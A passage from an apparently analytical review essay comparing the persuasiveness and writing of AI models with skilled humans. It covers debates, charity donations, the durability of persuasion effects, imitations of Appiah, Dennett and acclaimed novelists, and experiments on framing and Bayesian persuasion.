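Suppose the debaters average 51 words, and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the conversations. Its target for the remaining conversations is then (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring its final average to 51.

With these limits on speed and length, the AI's lead over coached debaters fell to 0.0 points. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the slow or the fast AI, so this is good evidence that producing more text, faster, caused the AI's advantage. Speed and length changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

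People will disagree about which comparison is fair. Speed is a real ability, and an organisation that uses AI to persuade people has no reason to slow it down. But the experiment's rules made humans slower than they had to be, because nobody could paste in prepared text and persuaders couldn't start typing while their partner was writing. A campaign worker with a file of good answers would have lost less time. Even when slowed, the AI matched some of the best debaters in the world, message for message, after those debaters had trained against it.

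### What the number of claims can explain

Hackenburg and colleagues think that writing more text in less time helps the AI persuade because it leaves room for more facts. They used an automated system to pick out the checkable claims in each conversation and verify them with web searches. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down.

They then compared 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. The average number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect between groups. On this scale, going from 10 claims to 20 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. They also predicted each participant's final attitude from the number of claims and whether the persuader was human. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between human and AI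 persuaders.

This evidence is weaker than the experiment with the slowed AI, because the researchers counted the claims rather than assigning them at random. For instance, a participant who is starting to agree may keep the conversation going and so hear more claims. Persuasion would then be causing some of the claims, and the statistics would look much the same. The close fit of 89% is also less impressive than it sounds, because it is based on only 13 group averages.

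Slowing the AI also changed more than the facts it presented. Participants rated the slow version's arguments about 12 points weaker and felt they had learned about 12 points less. They felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less as well, by 6 to 7 points each.

Telling a model to use more evidence is not a dependable way to make it persuasive. Chen and colleagues used the same information instruction as the *Science* study and found no overall benefit. The instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. They also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Using named sources and numbers had no detectable association with persuasion, while urging people to take concrete action had the strongest association. These are also correlations, and a chatbot may suggest signing a petition only once the other person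 has started to agree. The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because this one rated how prominent sources and numbers were, while the *Science* study counted claims.

Even if the number of claims matters, it could matter for several reasons. Each fact might add a little to the overall persuasive effect. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person cares about. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the items on it. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

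The last possibility is the most worrying, and some evidence fits it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. How strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

### Raising money for a charity

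Because agreeing with a statement costs nothing, the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the AI to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

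Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

This answers the objection, at least for small sums, that participants only told researchers what they wanted to hear. But the participants had just received the pound, and giving away some of it is much easier than signing up for a monthly payment. The canvassers also worked by text, so they couldn't use their voices and faces as doorstep fundraisers can.

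### How much was left later

Several of these studies followed up with their participants. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the American election experiment, about a third remained. Both are substantial shares for a conversation of a few minutes.

Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer, contacting participants from all four experiments again in September 2026. Between five and ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their attitudes again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers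 had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

Most of AI's advantage over skilled humans disappears within a year, but some of it lasts. An effect of 1.9 points from one 14-minute chat could still matter if people had such conversations every week and the effects added up, but nobody has shown that the effects add up. The follow-up also measured attitudes toward the same policies, so it could show whether changes in those attitudes lasted but not whether people's values changed.

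### Arguing a case and framing an issue

A more basic problem with using these experiments to compare AI with influential thinkers is that, in nearly all of them, the persuader had to argue for a position somebody else had written. One of the statements in Chen and colleagues' study was that the federal minimum wage should rise from $7.25 an hour to $15. That statement already implies a problem, low pay, and proposes a remedy, so in Entman's terms much of the framing is complete before the conversation begins. If a persuader convinced people that the minimum wage was a distraction and that the real issue was who owns the companies, this experiment would count that as a failure, even though it is the kind of change that made Marx influential. A rating of agreement would also miss a frame that changed only people's reasons, as in the affirmative action study by Kinder and Sanders.

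The persuaders could frame the issue to some extent by choosing what to emphasize. In 71% of the human conversations in the 2026 study, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. They did no better than the humans who led with facts, and the AI beat them by 6.0 points. This may be weak evidence that skilled emphasis isn't a powerful tool in a short conversation. It is weak because the persuaders described their own approaches, and those who chose stories may have differed in other ways from those who chose facts. Experiments that change the presentation but keep the content the same are a better test.

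A 2019 debate shows that a speaker can supply more facts but frame them less persuasively. Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion, faced IBM's Project Debater, a system built for debating, before a live audience. Project Debater argued that governments should subsidise preschools, and Natarajan argued against. In the audience, 58% said the machine had done more to enrich their knowledge, compared with 20% for Natarajan. Yet support for the machine's side fell from 79% to 62%, while support for Natarajan's rose from 13% to 30%. He offered fewer facts but fitted them into a clearer account of what the question was really about.

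That was one debate, against a system far weaker than today's models, and the side that started with 79% support had more room to lose support than to gain it. But the debate was spoken, with speeches of similar length, so the machine couldn't win by producing five times as many words.

The same is true of most of the work that made thinkers famous. Someone writing an essay or a book has months to find the right facts, and readers go at their own speed, so being able to reply in under a second helps a persuader very little. The closest evidence comes from the static messages in the early comparisons, where people and models were about equally persuasive. Those models are now old, and no one expected the human writers' work to last.

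## Do readers rate AI writing as highly as that of admired thinkers?

Most of the people who wrote the static messages in those early comparisons had no following. A smaller group of studies compares models with people whose work readers already admire: a newspaper ethicist, a philosopher and fifty acclaimed authors. Participants judged which text was more useful, better written or more like the real author's. General readers mostly rated the models' short texts as highly as the human ones, or higher. Expert readers were more critical, though many favored the models' writing when the models had been further trained on a single author's books. All the models were released before 2025, so the results don't show what newer ones can do.

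### GPT-4 as an advice columnist

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' moral dilemmas in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) gave 20 dilemmas from the column to a version of GPT-4. One came from a man who had never told his spouse, a hard-working doctor, that a trust fund paid him $25,000 a month. The column published the dilemmas between May and August 2023, and the model was trained on text up to September 2021, so its training data could not have included Appiah's answers. The researchers included another of his replies in the prompt as an example of style, and reworded the prompt until the model's answers matched his in length, at a median of about 320 words.

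The judges were 100 people recruited online, 90 business students at the Wharton School, and 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi). Some judges saw one answer at a time and rated its usefulness from 1 to 7. Others saw both answers to a dilemma, without labels, and chose the more useful one.

| Judges | Appiah's average rating | GPT-4's average rating | Choices won by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
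| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 (60%) |
| Business students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 (51%) |
| Ethics experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 (55%) |

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) reanalysed these data in a journal article, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. Across all judges, GPT-4's advice was rated 0.08 standard deviations higher than Appiah's, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.16 to 0.30. Any real advantage for Appiah was probably no more than about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. When choosing directly between the two, judges picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time, but only the online participants showed a clear preference.

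The expert result is much less certain. Only 11 experts made the 110 choices, and the confidence interval runs from a two-to-one preference for Appiah to a three-to-one preference for GPT-4. The experts showed no sign of preferring Appiah, but the interval is too wide to conclude that they found the two equal.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) used a newer model and many more raters. It found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the study had 900 raters and 50 dilemmas, and ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training data overlapped in time with at least some of the columns. The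 model may therefore have been trained on some of Appiah's answers, a possibility that the design of the smaller study ruled out.

### What the judges may have rewarded

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, objects to using crowds as judges at all. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he argues that someone reading quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about long and hard. Using an expert panel only partly addresses this objection, because its members took a median of 39 minutes to compare the answers to about ten dilemmas. That is about four minutes per dilemma, which is enough time to read two short columns but not to think about them for long.

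Scientific American's later article *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* adds that people don't always recognise good advice, and that experts don't always give it. In one series of experiments, people learning a word game did no better with advice from its top scorers than with advice from low scorers. If expertise doesn't guarantee good advice, then Appiah's may not be good either, even though he is a famous ethicist, and matching it is less impressive than it seems, whichever way the judges voted.

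The model's tone may also explain the high ratings. Its reply to the man with the trust fund discusses why he might have kept the secret, points out that his spouse could have chosen to work less, praises his wish to be honest and ends with encouragement. Few readers would object to any of it. Terwiesch and Meincke suggest that the ratings may come from GPT-4's tuning, which probably made it agreeable and likely to avoid controversy.

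In a related study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing whether GPT-4 or a person had written them, and they rated GPT-4's higher. Undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, which set a much lower standard than Appiah's writing. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to GPT-4's style. Giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's prose, as the Wharton team did, reduces the influence of style but doesn't remove it, because a model can copy a columnist's format and still be smoother or more flattering than he is.

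Average ratings also favour safe advice. Suppose half the readers give a column 7 because it changes how they see their problem, and the other half give it 1. Its average is 4, lower than that of a column that everyone finds mildly helpful and rates 5. Terwiesch and Meincke raise this point themselves and say that a person with a dilemma might be better off with the divisive advice, since they lose little by ignoring it. The problem is more serious when the test is meant to identify influential thinkers, who often divide their readers. Averaging the views of American philosophers and literary critics, for example, would have obscured Derrida's importance.

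### When readers know the source

All of those judges worked without labels, but readers of a real column know who wrote it. So Meincke and colleagues ran an experiment with 642 online participants, using the same dilemmas and GPT-4's answers. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4% of the time. A second group read the human's and the AI's answers, labeled as such, and picked the AI's as more useful 46.8% of the time. A third group read the answers without labels and picked the AI's 53.7% of the time.

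The last two figures give the clearest comparison, because both groups read the same texts and answered the same question. Revealing the source lowered the share favoring the AI by about 7 percentage points. The larger rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is harder to interpret. Reading the answers may have improved people's opinion of the AI's advice, but the question also changed from whose advice they wanted to which advice was more useful.

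On four of the 20 dilemmas, people were less likely to choose the AI after reading its answer. These dilemmas, such as whether to move beach gear left to hold a spot, were less emotional than the others. Appiah told the reader plainly what to do, which in Entman's terms is a remedy, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. Four dilemmas are too few to support a theory, but they suggest that agreeable prose is a disadvantage when readers want a verdict.

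### Picking out the real Dennett

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote widely read books on consciousness and free will. For *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser further trained GPT-3 on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles, which he supplied. They asked Dennett and the model ten questions, including what a self is and whether a robot could have beliefs, and collected four answers from the model to each. They rejected model answers that were too short and two others that were unsuitable, but did not select for quality.

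Participants saw the five answers to each question in random order and tried to pick Dennett's. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers expected experts on Dennett's work to be right at least 80% of the time, but the 25 experts were right 51% of the time. Readers of a philosophy blog, most of whom had advanced degrees in philosophy, were right 48% of the time. Ordinary participants, who were asked to find the answer by a real philosopher, were right 24% of the time, which is too close to 20% to rule out guessing.

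The experts' score understates how well they could recognize Dennett's answers, because each question set one of his against four of the model's. They chose his answer 51% of the time and each of the model's about 12% of the time on average. Nine of the model's 40 answers fooled none of the experts. The experts also rated how much each answer sounded like Dennett on a five-point scale, giving his own answers an average of 3.73 and the model's 2.34.

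Non-experts judged some of the worst answers very differently from experts. One answer called consciousness one of the "great unmeasured forces in the universe", and the experts gave it 1.20 for resembling Dennett. Ordinary participants gave it 3.59 for resembling a real philosopher, higher than the 3.11 they gave Dennett's own answers on average. The two groups answered slightly different questions, and a philosopher other than Dennett might well have written the sentence. But the gap also shows how much a profound tone can raise a text's ratings among readers who don't know the subject.

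On two questions, more experts chose one of the model's answers than chose Dennett's. Asked about robots with beliefs, Dennett joked that the best way to make one was still to have a baby, and five of the 25 experts recognised this answer as his. Eleven chose an answer from the model that said some robots already had beliefs, which was closer to some of Dennett's early work. Dennett later said he wished he had added a sentence to his own answer. An imitation can apparently be chosen over the real answer because it is more typical of the author. In another sign of this, Schwitzgebel and colleagues found that, allowing for length, the model's answers shared more five-word phrases with Dennett's published work than his own new answers did.

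GPT-3 is a very old model, and its successors would probably do better on this test. But the test would still count an answer that improved on Dennett's philosophy as a poor imitation, because the correct answer was by definition the one he gave. The answers were also at most 146 words long, too short to develop an argument. The researchers assumed that experts could easily have told Dennett from the model in a proper conversation.

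### Fifty authors and their imitators

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had professional writers judge quality directly. They recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. These writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The writers and models worked from the same brief, which contained 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

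The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then judged pairs of passages, one by a human and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own passages. The human passages were by the 28 writers, not by Atwood or Rushdie. Readers saw the real author's passage only as a reference when they judged style, and nobody was asked whether a model's passage was better than the real author's.

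In a second round, the researchers made a separate version of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors.

1. They bought the author's complete works and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words.
2. They had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage.
3. They trained the author's model to produce the original passage from the description, so that it learned how this author turns events into prose. They left out the passages that the human writers had been asked to imitate.

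Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the underlying preferences. If readers pick the AI passage in a share p of comparisons, the odds of picking it are p/(1 − p), and the odds of picking the human passage are (1 − p)/p. Dividing the first by the second gives:

odds ratio = [p/(1 − p)]²

The tuned models' odds ratio of 8.16 for style among the trained writers therefore means they won about 74% of comparisons. The table gives all the results as shares. Those for the prompted models come from this formula, and those for the tuned models are the researchers' own estimates.

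| Readers and question | Prompted models won | Tuned models won |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

When the models had only the brief, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages, while general readers slightly preferred the models'. After tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, though the trained writers only modestly preferred their quality.

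The trained writers seem to have been put off largely by prose that was recognisably machine-written. A commercial detector identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI but only 3% of the tuned ones. Among prompted passages, those the detector scored as more machine-like did worse with the trained writers, partly because they contained more clichés. These features didn't put general readers off. General readers also hardly agreed with one another about which passages were better. On a scale from 0 (the agreement expected by chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), they scored 0.12 on the quality of the tuned passages, compared with 0.67 for the trained writers. The trained writers were evidently responding to real differences between the passages, and they chose the tuned AI passages more often than not.

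The second round tested only 30 AI passages, one from each tuned model, but in 28 of the 30 cases, both kinds of readers combined preferred the AI's passage for quality more than half the time. Tuning a model and generating the text cost a median of only $81 per author. As further support, Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages and 54% preferred the AI's. People who choose to take such a quiz are not a representative sample, but the figure is close to how general readers rated the prompted models.

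A passage of fiction with its events laid out in advance is very different from a political essay. The brief is the most important difference for framing. Both sides were told what to write about and had to decide only how to write it, so the study tests almost only style. In Appiah's column, the writer also had to decide what the problem was.

### Presentation and substance in debates

Debate judges can score an argument's style and substance separately. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, in 100 six-turn debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were, naming a winner and scoring 11 aspects of quality from 0 to 100.

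The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. It generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most aspects of substance, including convincingness, evidence and originality. Newer models have beaten champion debaters at changing people's minds, though with much longer messages.

The equal score for originality is a good result for the model, but it measures only how original the arguments seemed to the raters. Someone who has never followed a debate about drug policy may find a thirty-year-old argument fresh. To know whether an argument was new, one would have to compare it with what people had already said.

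### What imitation borrows

The closest imitations needed the most material from the person imitated. The Dennett model was trained on his books and articles, and the literary models were tuned on each author's complete works. GPT-4's instructions included one sample of Appiah's column, and its training data probably included many others. Dennett spent decades working out positions that the model could repeat in his voice, so its imitation doesn't show whether a model could have reached them first.

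Imitation can still help ideas spread, as it did when the Yale critics applied Derrida's method to new books. A model that can write a plausible paragraph of Dennett on any topic could similarly help spread the ideas of a thinker who has already written a lot. But the Dennett model sometimes attributed views to him that he would have rejected. In one answer, it compared treating chimpanzees humanely to treating a stone well.

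Preferring a text also doesn't show that a reader has adopted its view. Appiah's judges said which advice was more useful, but not what they now thought the man with the trust fund should do. In the Oxford-style debates, however, raters tended to move towards the side they had named as the winner, whether a human or the model had argued it. Good arguments may have changed their minds, or raters who were already coming round to a position may have judged its defender more favourably.

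People can also adopt a view from a text without believing that the text influenced them. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), researchers asked ChatGPT whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued for the sacrifice under some wordings of the question and against it under others. The researchers considered its reasons well phrased but not very deep. They showed this advice to Americans and asked for their own judgment. According to Scientific American, readers' judgments tended to follow the advice, although they didn't believe it had swayed them. The analysis covered only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly say what the advice was and who had given it, so less attentive readers may have been affected differently.

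## Can AI change judgments by reframing an issue?

ChatGPT's advice about sacrificing one person to save five argued for an answer, but a frame can change a judgment without arguing for anything, as the two news stories about the Klan rally did. Few researchers have tested whether a language model's framing has this effect, which requires changing what a text emphasizes while keeping its subject and accuracy the same. In the clearest experiment, people who read a model's liberal version of two historical events were afterward about 8 points further left on a 100-point scale than people who read the same model's conservative version.

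### Writing in a frame on request

The linguist George Lakoff argued that people think of the nation as a family, so their ideas about raising children shape their politics. In the "strict father" frame, authority exists to keep order and discipline, while in the "nurturing parent" frame it exists to care for people and help them grow. Asghari and Nenno (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*, tested whether models could write in these two frames and eight others, including "us vs. them". They gave GPT-4 and four small open models only the name of a frame and asked for an original story, a Bible passage or a science fiction plot that evoked it. Two annotators judged the results, and a third settled their disagreements.

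About 90% of GPT-4's texts evoked the right frame, compared with 55% to 78% for the small models. Across all the models, texts succeeded more often with the nurturing parent frame (89%) than with the strict father frame (70%). Many failures came close, such as a story about a dictator, whom the annotators did not accept as a strict father. Even among the Bible and science fiction texts that evoked the right frame, about a third contained invented details.

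Models could also recognise the frames, though less reliably. Llama-3-70B identified the strict father frame in all 16 texts that had it and the nurturing parent frame in all 20, but it also identified each in about 15% of the texts written for other frames. The older and much smaller Llama-2-7B identified the nurturing parent frame in 62% of those other texts.

This falls short of reframing a public issue. In one of the strict father stories, a man threatens to ground his daughter for a month because she came late to dinner and her room is a mess. To use the same frame in politics, a writer would have to present something like unemployment benefit as a reward for indiscipline. The researchers didn't ask for that or measure whether the stories changed anyone's opinion.

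### Framing that nobody requested

Models also frame issues without being told to. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles written by humans with summaries by 27 models. A jury of three GPT models decided whether each summary was framed to portray a specific view. The larger models, such as those in the GPT and Claude families, framed the news more often than the human writers did, while small, older models often framed it less. Both humans and models framed political news most often. Models further trained on the BBC summaries had framing rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower, so developers can apparently reduce this framing.

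The measure is open to question, though. One BBC summary reported that tagging basking sharks off Scotland had given scientists "valuable insights" into the fish. GPT-3 wrote that several sharks arriving in Scottish waters had been tagged. The study counts GPT-3's sentence as the framed one, saying it hints at danger to the sharks, but many readers would find "valuable" more loaded. Length may also explain part of the gap, because the texts the jury called framed averaged 147 words and the others 83. And a framing rate doesn't show which way the texts leaned or whether readers noticed.

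### One history in four versions

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on readers. The study's 1,912 American participants each read short accounts of two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was the campaign by the Third World Liberation Front, a group of student organisations whose 1968 protests led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

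The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four versions. The first came from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote the others, which differed in their instructions:

- For the default framing, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher and gave it no political direction.
- For the liberal framing, they supplied liberal opinions drawn from survey data and had the model write from that perspective.
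- For the conservative framing, they did the same with conservative opinions.

All three of the model's versions were factually accurate. After each account, participants answered questions about related present-day issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

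In the table below, Cohen's d is Hedges' g without the correction for sample size. One step on the five-point scale equals 25 points on a 100-point scale.

| Version | Average opinion (1 to 5) | Difference from Wikipedia | Same difference on a 100-point scale | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | +2.5 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | +5.3 | 0.28 |
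| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −2.8 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The liberal framing had about twice the effect of the default, and it moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by similar amounts. The conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservative readers. Shu and colleagues suggest that the instruction to write as a conservative may have conflicted with the model's usual leaning, while the liberal instruction matched it.

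The evidence on the default framing is weaker. The effect was significant across all readers but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence of no effect in each group. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, so these results don't contradict the overall one, but they make it less certain. The liberal leaning doesn't seem limited to the two events, though, because GPT-4o also tended to write liberal-framed accounts of other protests and riots, even without being told to act as a historian.

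Wikipedia is also not a neutral baseline, because its editors choose what to emphasize. And GPT-4o's prose may have been easier to read, or different in some other way unrelated to framing. Comparing the liberal version with the conservative one largely avoids both problems, because the same model wrote them about the same events. Their readers' averages were 0.31 steps apart, or nearly 8 points out of 100. This figure isn't comparable to the chatbots' persuasive effects in the earlier experiments, because a gap between two opposed texts will naturally be larger than a gap between one text and a control group.

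Unlike the people those chatbots asked to agree with a stated policy, readers in this study weren't asked to agree with anything, and the questions went beyond the events they had read about. Some readers seem to have applied a way of seeing one old strike to strikes in general, which is closer to what influential thinkers achieve. But the frames were the familiar liberal and conservative ones, and participants gave their opinions immediately after reading. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release about the study, calls the effects modest but says they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts, which the study couldn't test in a single sitting.

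### What tailoring and conversation left unchanged

If framing matters, it may seem odd that Argyle and colleagues gained nothing clear by changing how a model presented its case. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on how schools should handle controversial topics. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view, or for a position on the issue if the participant was neutral, in one of four ways:

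1. It wrote one generic message.
2. It wrote one message for that particular person, using details such as age, religion, income and political ideology.
3. It held a six-turn conversation in which it gave arguments.
4. It held a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from counselling, in which it asked questions that might lead people to their own reasons for changing their minds. It had instructions not to introduce new arguments.

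Participants typically moved 2.5 to 4 points further towards the model's side than control groups, who read or chatted about board games. The motivational interview was often the weakest method and had no clear effect on views of immigration, while the other three did about equally well. The study had enough participants to reliably detect differences of about 2 points between methods.

They also checked whether the model's argument stayed the same across the four methods. They had GPT-4o state each text's core argument in one sentence, then turned the sentences into coordinates that place similar meanings close together. The full texts formed a separate cluster for each method, but the core arguments overlapped strongly, so the methods had mostly changed the presentation rather than the argument.

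That makes the result weak evidence about framing, because a new frame would also have changed the argument. If one message had presented immigration as a cure for labour shortages and another as a way to reunite families, their one-sentence summaries would have been quite different. GPT-4 knew enough about each person to choose different frames for a retired churchgoer and a young atheist, but it seems to have made roughly the same case to both. (The check is coarse, since a one-sentence summary can miss a subtle change of emphasis.) The experiments are therefore evidence against using demographic tailoring or short conversations to improve a given argument, though Argyle and colleagues warn that other kinds of tailoring might work, and newer models have since gained from longer conversations.

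Another result from Argyle and colleagues suggests that the choice of value can matter. They asked participants whether people on the other side of the issue were reasonable and deserved respect. Changing someone's policy view usually had little effect on the answer. Respect rose clearly only in the two kinds of conversation about schools. GPT-4 had argued for tolerance of diversity in many of these, which the researchers suggest may explain the rise. If so, the value the model appealed to affected a judgment beyond the policy itself. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and a proper test would assign the value at random.

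### Moral reframing and stories

Moral reframing is the most direct way to choose the value a message appeals to. For example, a campaigner who wants conservatives to support a climate law might present it as protecting the nation's security or the purity of its rivers. But in the *Science* study, telling models to use this technique made them less persuasive.

Moral reframing may be less dependable than its reputation suggests, whether a person or an AI uses it. *Green and Good?* (2024) tested five moral frames for climate messages on 715 American adults. Matching the frame to a reader's moral values did not increase support for policies or make the message seem more effective, but a mismatched frame made it seem less effective. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) argues that moral reframing of climate change does work, provided that communicators don't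 start from incorrect assumptions. If a model is told only that its reader votes Republican and guesses her values from a stereotype, a correct guess may help little, and a wrong one may make the message seem less effective.

Several experiments have compared complete messages written by models with those written by people. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 wrote messages about policies ranging from a public smoking ban to an assault weapons ban. These messages changed support by about 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale, roughly as much as messages by members of the public did.

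*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared GPT-4.5, a newer model, with human writers who had more expertise or incentive to write persuasively. In two experiments, participants read six social media posts asking for donations to different charities. They rated how persuasive each post was and could give the charity part of a ten-cent bonus. In the first experiment, the human writers had an academic background in the behavioural sciences, so they probably knew something about framing research. In the second, they were ordinary Americans who wrote the personalised posts for people in their own demographic group and had a financial incentive to raise as much as possible. The model's appeals outperformed the human ones, whether or not the appeals were personalised.

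*Perfectly to a Tee* (2024) compared personalised stories that a language model had helped to write with stories produced without one. Online participants thought the model-assisted stories conveyed their main lesson better (an average rating of 6.01, compared with 5.51). They rated the two kinds about equally authentic, although one person complained of a model-assisted story that "Anyone could have written it". These ratings don't measure whether the stories changed readers' judgments, because a reader can grasp a story's lesson without accepting it.

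All of these comparisons test whole messages, so they can't separate choosing a good frame from writing well. To separate the two, researchers could give a model and a skilled columnist the same five facts about night-time lorries and ask both to present a ban as a matter of children's health. In a second round, each would choose their own frame. If the model's lead over the columnist grew, that would be evidence that it was better at choosing frames.

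### A prosecutor, a judge and a frame

The experiments above show that a frame can change opinions, but not how it combines with the evidence a persuader then presents. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) studies this mathematically. It starts from Bayesian persuasion, a standard economic model in which a sender who will learn the truth commits in advance to a rule for what she will reveal. The receiver knows the rule and updates his belief correctly. The paper adds a frame to this model, so the process has four steps.

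1. The sender chooses a frame before she knows the facts of the case. The frame sets the receiver's starting belief, and it may do so for no good reason.
2. She commits to a rule that gives the probability of each signal in each possible state of the world.
3. She learns the true state and sends a signal according to the rule.
4. The receiver updates his starting belief using Bayes' rule and takes the action that now seems best to him.

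In the usual example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge convicts when he thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Suppose that 30% of defendants are guilty and the judge knows it. The prosecutor's best rule is to recommend conviction for every guilty defendant and for a share q of the innocent ones. If the judge starts with a belief p, then after hearing a recommendation to convict he believes in guilt with probability:

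p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The probability that a convicted defendant is guilty is at least 0.5 as long as q is no greater than p/(1 − p). With p at 0.3, the prosecutor can set q as high as 3/7. The probability of conviction is then p + (1 − p)q = 2p, or 0.6, so the judge convicts 60 of every 100 defendants although only 30 are guilty. He knows that half of the people he convicts are innocent, so he hasn't been fooled about the odds.

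Now suppose the prosecutor first frames the cases as part of a crime wave, and the judge's starting belief rises to 0.4. The prosecutor can raise q to 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The judge expects to convict 80% of defendants, since 2 × 0.4 is 0.8, but that rate would be right only if 40% of them were guilty. The frame doesn't change how many are guilty. If the true share is still 0.3, the actual conviction rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/3, or about 0.77.

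| Judge's starting belief | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (accurate) | 60 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 77 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 70 |

In the last row, the judge would convict everyone because of the frame alone, without hearing any recommendation. How much a sender gains therefore depends heavily on which beliefs a frame can produce, and the mathematics doesn't determine which beliefs those are.

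Tiny changes in belief can also have large effects when the sender can't adjust her rule. Suppose that an office policy fixes q at 0.5 and that 33% of defendants are guilty. A judge whose initial belief in guilt is 0.33 reaches only 0.496 after a recommendation to convict, so he never convicts. If a frame raises his initial belief to one third, he reaches exactly 0.5 and convicts about two thirds of all defendants. Dütting and colleagues prove that such jumps are typical whenever some signal is possible in every state. A sender with a fixed rule therefore has to predict the effect of her frame very precisely. When she can choose the frame and the rule together, her best achievable result changes smoothly with the receiver's belief, so small errors in prediction make little difference.

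### Searching for a frame with simulated readers

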